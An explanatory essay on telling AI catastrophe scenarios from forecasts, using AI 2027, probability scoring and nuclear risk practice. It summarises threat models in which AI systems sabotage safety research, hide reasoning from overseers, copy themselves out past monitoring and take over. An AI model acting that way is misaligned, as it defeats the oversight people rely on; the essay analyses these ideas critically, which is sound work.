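# How to judge whether worst-case AI catastrophe scenarios are credible, and how they differ from forecasts

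## What worst-case stories and forecasts about AI are

Some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future). They argue for this partly with stories about how it could happen and partly with estimates of how probable it is. A detailed, coherent story can still be very unlikely, and a probability can be given without any story, so the two need to be checked in different ways. People often confuse them in public debate.

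That argument reached a wide audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon later told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction. His fear is about later systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (keeping the aims of AI systems in line with those of people), replied that Coxon was right. In a post that NDTV's *Jacob's Right* (2026) reprinted, he put the probability above 10% within the next decade. News outlets then tried to explain how this might happen. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* uses "could" in its headline but switches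 to how AI "would" do it a few lines later.

The same shift from possibility to prediction occurs in a CNN wire story from that month, Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. It opens by saying that AI "could" kill the entire human species, and soon adds Hubinger's figure of more than 10%. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then calls extinction "the most likely outcome". Near the end, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says, "It's going to happen." Larsen was answering a question about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), not extinction, and he added a condition: unless people take deliberate steps to stop it. The story gives sceptics plenty of space, but a hurried reader could go from "could" to "going to happen" without seeing any new evidence for the stronger claim.

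The psychologists Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, gave people the spread of a product's performance and asked them to write natural sentences about it. When laptop batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5. Speakers use "can" for the extreme end of the range, which is usually the unlikely end. But in a further experiment, readers took "can" statements to describe probable outcomes. The experiments tested "can", mostly with everyday quantities, so applying them to "could" and human extinction is an extrapolation, though not a large one.

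Official definitions of probability words are inconsistent and incomplete. According to Teigen's *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022), "likely" means 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60–90% for NATO. The climate panel's reports also repeatedly use "can" and "could", which its scale doesn't define. Numbers can be ambiguous too. "More than 10%" covers everything from 11% to certainty, but conversational norms lead listeners to expect a value close to 10%, as Teigen explains for similar phrases. And Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reported Hubinger's figure as *under* 10%.

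### Scenario, forecast, threat model and warning

A scenario describes one way events could unfold, without necessarily giving its likelihood. Larsen gave CNN a short example in which a much smarter version of today's AI tricks a human into building and releasing a deadly virus. A scenario's value lies in its details, which critics can dispute. In the same CNN story, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, replied that making a working pathogen depends on sequence, temperature and ordering, and that one misplaced piece ruins the whole thing.

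A forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a stated date. An invented example is "There is a 3% probability that an AI-designed pathogen will have killed a million people by the end of 2035." Hubinger's post is close to a forecast because it specifies an event and a period, but it gives a lower bound instead of a probability.

The term "threat model" comes from computer security and means an account of how a specific harm would come about: who or what acts, with what abilities and access, and which safeguards fail. For example, an AI model doing routine programming work uses the passwords it holds for that work to copy itself to outside computers, and the company's monitoring misses the transfer. Unlike a scenario, which has dates and a plot, a threat model sets out conditions that researchers can turn into a list of things to test. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence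 for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI (2026)* used existing threat models to identify eight properties that a dangerous system would need, including strategic deception and the ability to replicate on its own, and then graded the quality of 19 recent experiments on them. It judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating that describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is not a probability.

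A warning is a statement that a danger deserves attention or action. *Doomsday tech*, an explainer from the news agency AFP published by Prothom Alo, describes one that hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures signed in 2023, which called for the risk of extinction from AI to be taken as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war. A warning can be right even if the danger never arrives. Coxon's post is also a warning, but it includes a factual claim about what AI developers believe. A good survey of developers could confirm that claim without showing whether the developers are right.

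Not everyone distinguishes scenarios from forecasts. Israel Hayom (2026) describes AI 2027, a well-known story of AI takeover, as "a scenario forecasting" that superintelligent systems would sideline humanity. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) trace several routes from an initial failure to extinction, but they state that such possibilities "should not be confused with established forecasts" and decline to estimate the probability of any of them.

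People can also believe a forecast without putting much weight on particular scenarios. Soares told CNN that he worries about an AI that does not need to take over existing nuclear weapons because it can start from almost nothing and build its own. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the point to AFP by analogy, saying that chimpanzees, if asked how humans could wipe them out, probably could not give all the right answers. If that is correct, refuting one story does little to weaken the forecast, but the forecast also needs support from something other than the stories.

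### The main families of catastrophe story

Most of the stories fall into one of four types. In misuse stories, people do the harm and AI makes them better at it. One example is the bioweapon case in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), which draws on a report by the research organisation RAND. In that case humans, not an autonomous AI, oversee and carry out the attack. In loss-of-control stories, AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. Many of these include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do it faster. The AI doesn't have to hate anyone. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI turns the Earth into paper clip factories because someone asked it for paper clips. In stories about the gradual loss of human influence, there is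 no single disaster, and people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki count this as existential only if the loss is permanent and no realistic way of reversing it remains. In conflict stories, AI starts or worsens a war between states, above all a nuclear one. RAND's researchers concluded that strict safeguards in command systems rule this out "at present", but that this could change if militaries build AI into the chain of decisions.

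The families of scenarios overlap. Russell's example of an out-of-control AI that persuades people to start a nuclear war is both a loss-of-control story and a conflict story. The families are still useful for checking scenarios because each depends on different facts. For example, evidence that a model deceives its testers is relevant to loss of control but has little bearing on whether a terrorist group could produce a virus in quantity.

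### Two meanings of probability

In 1662, the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against attaching probabilities to AI doom, starts with this case because anyone with the same records could check his calculation. Graunt's figure is a probability in the sense of a long-run frequency, meaning the share of a large number of cases in which something happens.

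Probability can also mean a degree of belief, or how confident a person is in a claim given what they know. Someone who gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning next month's election can't have counted how often the candidate wins it, because it will happen only once. The rules of arithmetic still apply (the chances of winning and not winning must add up to 100%), but two people can follow them all and still give the candidate different chances.

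Any probability given for human extinction from AI, whether 0.01% or 90%, must be a degree of belief, because humanity has never gone extinct and there are no past AI transitions from which to calculate a failure rate. The same is true of P(doom), the common shorthand for a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Wording can hide this, since "there is a 10% chance" sounds like a fact about the world, while "I am 10% sure" sounds like a report on the speaker. Teigen's review finds that people do hear such phrases differently.

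Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that the percentages people give for AI catastrophe are "absolutely unscientific". He is right if he means that nobody has measured the risk. The Cosmos Institute essay goes further and argues that a number no observation could correct conveys nothing about the world. That seems too strong, because a belief about extinction rests on other beliefs that events can correct, such as whether AI systems will take over AI research or whether safety training will keep working as models grow more capable. The essay itself recommends testing claims like these. It does establish that nothing forces the final number to change when the smaller claims turn out right or wrong. Each person has to explain how their number depends on those claims, and few people do.

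### Scoring a forecast

We can learn little about a forecaster from a single forecast of 70%. With many forecasts, we can check the forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happen.

A useful forecast needs more than calibration. Suppose 50 of 100 events happen. One forecaster gives every event a 50% chance. Another gives a 90% chance to 50 of the events, 45 of which happen, and a 10% chance to the other 50, 5 of which happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second is useful, because only the second separates the likely events from the unlikely ones.

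The Brier score captures the difference. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, written as a number from 0 to 1, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Because the difference is squared, confident errors raise the score sharply. Over the 100 events above, the forecaster who always said 50% averages 0.25, and the one who sorted them averages 0.09.

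The method breaks down for extinction because the scores can be worked out only if humanity survives. Suppose three people give probabilities of 0.1%, 10% and 90% for human extinction by 2036. If humanity is still here in 2036, their scores are 0.000001, 0.01 and 0.81, where lower is better. Anyone alive to check will therefore find that the lowest forecast scored best, even if the real danger was considerable. A good record on other questions helps somewhat, but forecasters mostly earn such records on short-range questions with plenty of precedents, and as the Cosmos Institute essay points out, that skill may not carry over to an event with none.

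### Why a story has no score

A worst-case story usually states no probability (*p*), and it has no outcome (*o*) to check because saying something "could" happen sets no deadline by which the claim turns out false. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised this objection in the CNN report, saying that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Rewriting the story as dated claims that an outsider could check would fix this.

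According to the Los Angeles Times article, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that within months a swarm of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) could be capable of "taking over" the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He said this could do billions of dollars of damage. Some experts called the idea of bots overtaking the whole internet far-fetched. Neither side can be proved wrong as the claim is worded, because "within months" has no end date, "taking over" could mean almost anything, and AI agents could be "capable of" a takeover without anyone using them for one.

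A checkable version of a worst-case story might read: "By 30 June 2027, AI agents will have run a botnet without a person choosing its targets, and a named insurer will have put the damage at $1 billion or more." Suppose a worried person gives this a 10% chance and a doubter gives it 1%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, would be 0.01 and 0.0001 if nothing happens, and 0.81 and 0.98 if the attack comes. The scores differ little when nothing happens, so a fair comparison needs many such claims. To test whether AI agents are capable of such an attack, a separate claim would be needed about what they can do in a controlled test by a certain date.

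Rewriting a threat model as a dated forecast also loses something. If the botnet attack forecast for June 2027 came a year later, the forecast would be wrong but the threat model could still be right. It is just as easy to read too much into a correct forecast. If the botnet appeared on time, that would be evidence about one early step, not about the extinction that some longer story ends with. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that support for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway.

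## Working out what a scenario claims, with AI 2027 as the example

Before anyone can judge whether a story about AI is credible, they need to know what its authors are asserting. Five questions help with almost any text:

- Do the authors claim that the events are possible, plausible or likely?
- Which sentences carry a date and could turn out false?
- Is the headline date the most likely date, or the date by which the event is as likely as not?
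- What has to hold for the rest to follow?
- Which details are only illustration?

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a good text to try them on. The non-profit AI Futures Project published it on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. Eli Lifland, another author, is a competitive forecaster, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

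### What happens in the story

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented company representing whichever American firm is ahead. In 2025 its AI agents are clumsy. By early 2026 they make its research on algorithms 50% faster. In February 2027 China steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its best system, Agent-2. A month later OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, only faster and more cheaply. AI systems then do more and more of the research that produces their successors, and by the end of 2027 they outperform people at everything.

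The newer systems also develop aims that nobody intended. Testers find that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety-research tasks, as if it had been sabotaging them. A whistleblower leaks a memo about this in October 2027, and a committee of company managers and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while OpenBrain's Chinese rival is two months behind.

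In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, the successor wins the trust of the government and the military, and robots build factories that build more robots. In 2029 the United States and China agree to replace their AIs with a shared one, not realising that it is a compromise between two misaligned systems. In mid-2030 the shared AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

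In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and switches to a safer way of building AI. Lifland said in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, that the new American AIs turn out to be aligned, but people have only a few months to test them and can't be sure they are.

### Possible, plausible or likely

In the foreword to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario their "best guess" and say their goal is "predictive accuracy". That is a much stronger claim than saying the scenario is possible. But they also describe it as one of many possible futures, and they admit in the preface to the PDF edition that "much of this is guesswork".

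Separating the main claims from the details reconciles these statements. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write what it thought most likely on timing, misalignment and government involvement, but then had to fill in many specifics that it thought unlikely. For example, the AIs in the story come to value things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as power and resources, as ends in themselves. Lifland recalled giving that outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

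Picking the most likely event at every point would have distorted the story in another way. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who picks the most likely outcome for each month will always leave it out. Yet if the months are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. A realistic story should therefore include some strange events, even though each particular one is improbable.

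AI 2027 also uses different methods for its two endings. The race ending follows what seemed most plausible to the team at each step. The slowdown ending starts from the same point but follows what the team thought would most likely leave humans in control, so it describes what success might look like without claiming that success is likely. Lifland said the team had tried to write a good ending that didn't rely on solving alignment in two or three months, and found nothing that seemed realistic. That helps show how pessimistic the team was, but a failure to imagine a good outcome is weak evidence that none exists.

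### Which sentences could turn out false

Some of the most checkable claims in *AI 2027* are in its footnotes, which give benchmark scores. Other claims look equally precise but are included only for the sake of the story.

| Statement in *AI 2027* | How to treat it |
|---|---|
| In mid-2025, AI agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability | Check it against published scores |
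| In mid-2026, China starts to merge its AI research into one national effort | Check it against news reports |
| In early 2026, AI makes the leading company's algorithmic research 50% faster | Check it roughly, because outsiders depend on surveys and estimates |
| In 2027, Agent-4 secretly works against its makers | Look for comparable behaviour in real systems |
| The committee votes 6–4 | Treat it as illustration |
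| A dozen biological weapons kill almost everyone in mid-2030 | Treat the method as illustration, and examine the claim behind it |

The biological weapons in AI 2027 illustrate a broader claim that people would not survive once misaligned AIs ran everything. Lifland calls that outcome "overdetermined", meaning that many different routes lead to it. As with Soares's forecast of extinction, refuting one route doesn't refute the broader claim. Checking the story's dated statements against events wouldn't test it either.

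### What the story depends on

AI 2027 puts several of its conditions in expandable boxes beside the main text, where a reader can easily skip them. One concerns a change in March 2027 of the story, when OpenBrain's AIs stop reasoning in English and start passing themselves strings of numbers that people can't read. AI 2027 says that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". Someone who expects AI reasoning to stay readable can therefore accept most of the scenario's assumptions and still reject the race ending.

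The committee's decision also depends on a close race, and in the story China is close only because it stole Agent-2. The scenario further assumes that one American company dominates. By early 2026 several companies were competing for the lead, so the AI Futures Project wrote a variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two competitors trail OpenBrain by only a month.

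### Why the most likely year can come before the median

The 2027 in the title is a mode, the single most likely year. It can be years away from the median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Here is an invented forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the AI Futures Project defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

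| Year of arrival | Probability | Probability of arrival by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 16% | 21% |
| 2028 | 12% | 33% |
| 2029 | 9% | 42% |
| 2030 | 7% | 49% |
| 2031 | 6% | 55% |
| 2032–2040 | 25% | 80% |
| After 2040 or never | 20% | |

The most likely year is 2027, since the 25% for 2032–2040 averages less than 3% a year over nine years. But the running total doesn't pass 50% until 2031, so the median is four years after the mode. This forecaster could call 2027 the most likely year and also give a 79% chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of it, without contradicting themselves.

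Forecasts like this have a long right tail because AGI can't arrive in the past but could be delayed for decades. One of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project added, in reply to a reader, that computing power and research staff are likely to grow more slowly further into the future, so if AGI doesn't come soon, the remaining probability spreads over more years.

When the team began drafting in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median was 2027. By publication it had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The team kept 2027 in the story partly because all the authors still considered it one of the likeliest years, and partly because, as Lifland told AXRP, moving everything back by a year or two would have meant a lot of rewriting.

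A reader in April 2025 could easily have missed all this. One box in AI 2027 describes the AIs' improvement during 2027 as "roughly our median guess", which refers to how fast they improve but looks like a statement about the year. Kokotajlo was blunter in a New York Times column, reprinted as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), saying "We predict" that AIs will be better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". A note added to the foreword on 22 November 2025 explains that the authors don't know exactly when AGI will arrive, that 2027 was their most likely year at publication, and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

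### How the authors' medians moved

The group listed its past estimates in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The medians for AGI were:

| When stated | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
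| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Both men moved their medians later after publication. Lifland's change in July 2025 came partly from corrections to the group's timelines model, which the blogger titotal had criticised in detail. These shifts are small compared with their earlier moves toward sooner dates. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018, and Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

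Several newspapers then reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his date for the end of the world. According to the AI Futures Project, the Guardian, the Independent and others overstated the change by comparing the old mode with a new model's output. They also mistook that output, which was based on Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's view. If "2028" means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026. The change looks a year larger to someone who starts from the 2027 in the title.

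In 2026 the estimates shifted back toward earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland made a change of similar size. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This milestone comes before AGI, so these dates don't belong in the table above.

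In August 2026 the forecasters reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had become slightly shorter again. A third forecaster, alongside Kokotajlo and Lifland, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The forecasters also wrote that their forecasts would now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Earlier supplements had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, although some of the forecasters had been assuming there would be none. The August figures are therefore hard to compare exactly with earlier ones. Under the new assumption, a new law that delayed AGI by three years would not make the forecasts wrong.

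### How the authors graded their 2025 predictions

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the story with what had happened so far. For each numerical prediction, it estimated a pace-of-progress multiplier, where 1 means that progress matches the story's pace and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. OpenAI's valuation is a rough example. It was $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. The story had the leading companies at $500 billion by June 2025, and OpenAI was there by October. The increase took about six months instead of two, or a third of the predicted pace.

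OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 was 74.5%, well short of the predicted 85%. Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace and judged most of the non-numerical predictions to be on track.

In AI 2027, progress from full coding automation to superintelligence takes up 2027, beginning 21 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025 and ending about 32 months after. At 65% of that pace, this period would begin after roughly 32 months and end after roughly 49, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

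Lifland and Kokotajlo's 65% depends heavily on how they combined the predictions. When they grouped predictions into categories and averaged those, the result was between 58% and 66%. When they counted every prediction separately, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, so the same facts could have produced a headline of "84% of the predicted pace". To see why the methods differ, suppose that five predictions about computing power each score 1.0 and one about valuation scores 0.4. The average of the six predictions is 0.9, but the average of the two categories is 0.7. Lifland and Kokotajlo think grouping is the better method, and it is reasonable not to let five closely related predictions count five times.

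What counts as the prediction matters just as much. The research organisation METR measures AI systems' time horizon, the length of task a system completes at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon for coding was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' April 2025 model. The curve they had displayed on the *AI 2027* website contained an error, and progress was 0.66 times as fast as that curve.

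In July 2026 the forecasters added that newer data pointed to about 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives a range of 70–90%, depending on the measures and the method. Part of the increase may come from changes to the set of predictions rather than faster progress. The forecasters dropped some predictions, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, and split one measure into two. They also recorded some clear misses. China had not centralised its AI research in mid-2026, and the survey they were using to track public concern about AI showed no increase, which they call their biggest error.

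These two authors graded their own work, so they have an interest in the result, but they published a spreadsheet that anyone can check. A larger limitation is that the grading covers only the early part of the story. Through 2026, the authors mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores, and they describe that part as much better grounded than the rest. The theft of Agent-2, the misaligned systems and the loss of human control all come later. Because the two endings share every event up to the committee's vote in late 2027, even a perfect score up to that point could not favour extinction over survival, or show that the AIs of 2027 will have Agent-4's goals.

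### Scenarios written for other purposes

According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?*, the AI Futures Project released a second long scenario, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026. It looks much like the first and moves year by year from 2027 to 2040, but the group introduces it as "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one "plausible enough to aim for". In it, the American and Chinese governments strike a deal that delays superintelligence until 2040.

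If no such deal happens, AI 2040 will not have been wrong, just as a doctor is not wrong when a patient ignores advice. The right tests are whether the plan could work and whether people should want it. The recommendation does contain one forecast, which is that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive government action. Much of the plan's urgency comes from that date. A reader who expects superintelligence in 2060 can reject the urgency without disputing anything about the deal.

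*AI 2040* also differs from the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, although people keep control in both. In a box beside the vote, *AI 2027* warns that its authors do not endorse many of the choices in either of its endings.

A third purpose is to explore a danger that the authors think others have neglected. In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published an essay called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as a memo from June 2028. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, it describes a world in which AI has displaced masses of white-collar workers, unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen by 38%. In this scenario, companies lay off staff and spend the savings on more AI, which leads to more layoffs, while the laid-off workers stop spending and default on their mortgages. In the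 preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, Citrini calls the essay "a scenario, not a prediction" and says it aims to leave readers better prepared for unlikely but severe outcomes.

Share prices fell in the days after the essay appeared. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The caution is justified, because investors had been selling on fears about AI for the previous year and nobody can say how much of the fall one essay caused. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. He points out that thousands of people panicked even though the broadcast included reminders that it was a drama.

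Some coverage dropped the label and presented the essay's supposition as a forecast. The headline of Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) continues "S&P 500 to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028". The trading firm Citadel Securities also treated the essay partly as a forecast. In the rebuttal that Lichtenberg reports, its analyst Frank Flight mocked the idea that the path of job losses "can apparently be inferred with significant certainty" from a hypothetical scenario, though the essay had claimed no such certainty.

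Flight's other arguments do bear on the scenario, because they concern whether the loop could run at all. He argues that replacing office workers on that scale would take vastly more computing power, that the demand would push up its price, and that companies would stop automating a task once AI cost more than a person. He also argues that the profits from automation would return to the economy through investment, dividends, taxes or spending, so total demand would not collapse as it does in the essay. If those points are right, the scenario is implausible as well as unlikely. Flight cites an 11% rise over the year in job postings for software engineers, which is evidence against the essay's picture of the present but only weak evidence about 2028.

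### Whether the packaging misleads

Critics have complained that the title and presentation of *AI 2027* mislead people. In online discussions with the authors, some objected that the year in the title was earlier than the authors' own median forecasts. They said that if 2027 passes quietly, the public will conclude that the whole subject was nonsense. One critic also argued that the footnotes, charts and long research supplements make guesses look like findings, and that a vivid story sounds confident even with disclaimers.

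One of the authors replied that choosing the most likely year is legitimate if the authors are open about it. Another participant argued that people deserve a warning about an early danger even when it is less than 50% likely to come that soon. The author said this point had probably influenced him, but he wasn't sure it had been decisive. He pointed to the boxes on uncertainty in the original text, but conceded that the team should probably have made its uncertainty about timing clearer at the start. He said the team had never expected so many readers. On AXRP, Lifland defended the format by saying that a vague account is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives critics something specific to dispute. He added that the second ending was partly meant to keep people from overestimating the authors' confidence.

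I think the critics are right about the title and the foreword, which had no plain statement about the mode and the medians for more than seven months. The defence of detail is also sound, because without the detail there would have been nothing to grade. I am less sure that a better disclaimer would have helped much. Citrini Research put one in the opening lines of its scenario, and Invezz still presented the scenario as a forecast in its headline.

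## What counts as a credible worst case in risk analysis

A clearly labelled scenario may still not be worth planning for. Engineers and emergency planners, who have sorted scenarios for decades, distinguish two meanings of "worst case". Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* defines the worst-case accident as the one with the gravest consequences that is physically possible, regardless of likelihood. The worst *credible* accident is the gravest one that analysts consider plausible or reasonably believable. A meteorite striking a chemical plant during a shift change is possible but not credible, so plant managers don't hold drills for it. Which scenarios are worth planning for depends largely on where analysts draw the line between possible and credible, and on their reasons for drawing it there.

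### Risk as a set of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, broke risk down into three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answers form a triplet of a scenario (*s*), its probability (*p*) and its damage (*x*). The risk is the full set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here is an invented set for a reservoir, assuming that at most one of the events happens.

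| Scenario | Probability over ten years | Deaths | Probability of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow floods a road | 5% | 1 | 6.1% |
| Partial breach, with warning | 1% | 20 | 1.1% |
| Sudden breach at night | 0.1% | 2,000 | 0.1% |

A description of the night-time breach, however vivid, fills in one cell of this table. It says nothing about the 0.1%.

Engineers often multiply each scenario's probability by its damage and add up the results, which here gives 0.05 + 0.2 + 2 = 2.25 expected deaths. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of a current engineering textbook, presents that sum before turning to the triplets as the more general definition. Kaplan and Garrick thought the sum misleading because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever their products match. They preferred the whole curve in the last column. The sum does show how much a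 cut-off can leave out, since ignoring scenarios with a probability below 0.5% would remove one of the reservoir's three rows and 89% of the expected deaths.

No list of scenarios is complete. Critics of nuclear risk studies said they weren't worried about the accidents analysts had listed but about those nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category called "other" and giving it a probability like the rest. The fact that nothing in this category has happened so far is always evidence about that probability. It carries some weight for a type of reactor with decades of operation behind it, but much less for AI systems more capable than any that exist, because they have no operating record.

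### The maximum credible accident

American nuclear regulators of the 1950s and 1960s worked without probabilities. A company that wanted to build a reactor had to show that people nearby would be safe in the "maximum credible accident", the worst accident experts found believable. For a water-cooled reactor, this was typically a break in the largest cooling pipe, with the containment building still intact. According to Mounfield, the phrase remained common in the industry until the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and its meaning varied with the type of reactor.

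The method gave a clear yes or no, but it left out any accident the experts called incredible. Frank Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority objected in 1967 that no logical line separates credible accidents from incredible ones, since an "incredible" accident is often a series of ordinary failures. He proposed assessing the whole range of accidents by how often each would happen and how much radioactivity it would release.

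The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) was a large-scale attempt to estimate the chance of a reactor accident. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes the method proposed by Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor. His team would use fault trees, which start from a failure such as "the core loses its cooling" and work back through every combination of broken parts that could cause it. Adding up the probabilities of these combinations would give the overall chance of an accident. Stephen Hanauer, a government adviser, was persuaded but wondered whether they dared attempt such a study yet.

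His doubts were reasonable. According to the NRC's own history, officials had wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, and the study met such harsh criticism that the commission disavowed its executive summary. The study's reputation recovered after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, which began with a small loss of coolant that operators' mistakes made worse. The study had taken this kind of accident seriously, while the old method had neglected it.

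Analysts who assign probabilities to accidents must still decide which accidents to include. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) criticised later nuclear plant assessments for counting only damage to the reactor core and leaving out the used fuel stored in pools. The probabilities used as inputs can also be wrong. In a comment under NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), an engineer recalled that WASH-1400 had applied his failure probability for a whole relief-valve system to a single valve.

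Fukushima is the best-known case in which the cut-off for credible accidents excluded the accident that happened. By 2011 the plant was designed to withstand a tsunami of about 6 metres. Its operator, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that an offshore earthquake could cause waves of up to 15.7 metres, but managers regarded the result as hypothetical and asked for more study. Under Japanese safety guidelines, designers also did not need to consider a long loss of mains power, because crews could be expected to restore it. On 11 March 2011 the earthquake cut the power lines, waves of roughly 14 metres flooded most of the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

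The reasons for those limits rested on a selective reading of the record (a huge tsunami had struck the same coast in 869) and on the assumption that an earthquake would not disable the lines and the generators together. A fault tree with the same assumptions would also have produced a reassuringly low probability of failure.

### The reasonable worst case in British emergency planning

The British government's National Risk Register, last updated in July 2026, is the public version of its classified assessment of the gravest risks to the country. Each entry sets out a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes as "the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes". In older guidance, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, the government asked departments for a scenario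 that was "challenging yet plausible" and drew on intelligence, data or historical precedent. The reason given was that nobody could compare the scenarios if one department sent in its worst case and another its best.

Departments then estimate how likely their scenario is. The scale has five bands:

| Score | Likelihood within the period |
|---|---|
| 5 | More than 25% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
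| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 1 | Less than 0.2% |

Officials estimate likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. They score impact separately, also from 1 to 5, and panels from industry, charities, universities and local bodies challenge the results. A cyber attack and a flood with the same likelihood score may not be equally frequent, because a 5% chance over two years is about 12% over five if the rate stays constant.

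The pandemic entry describes an unknown disease that makes half the population ill, and it scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. That likelihood score means a 5–25% chance over five years, which the guide labels "High". If the five-year chance stayed the same, the chance over 25 years would be between 23% and 76%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the same 5–25% band as "highly unlikely" for new cyber attack scenarios. According to The Record, those words come from a yardstick that British intelligence analysts use. Both labels make sense for their purpose, since a 10% chance of a pandemic is high for a disaster even though the pandemic probably won't happen.

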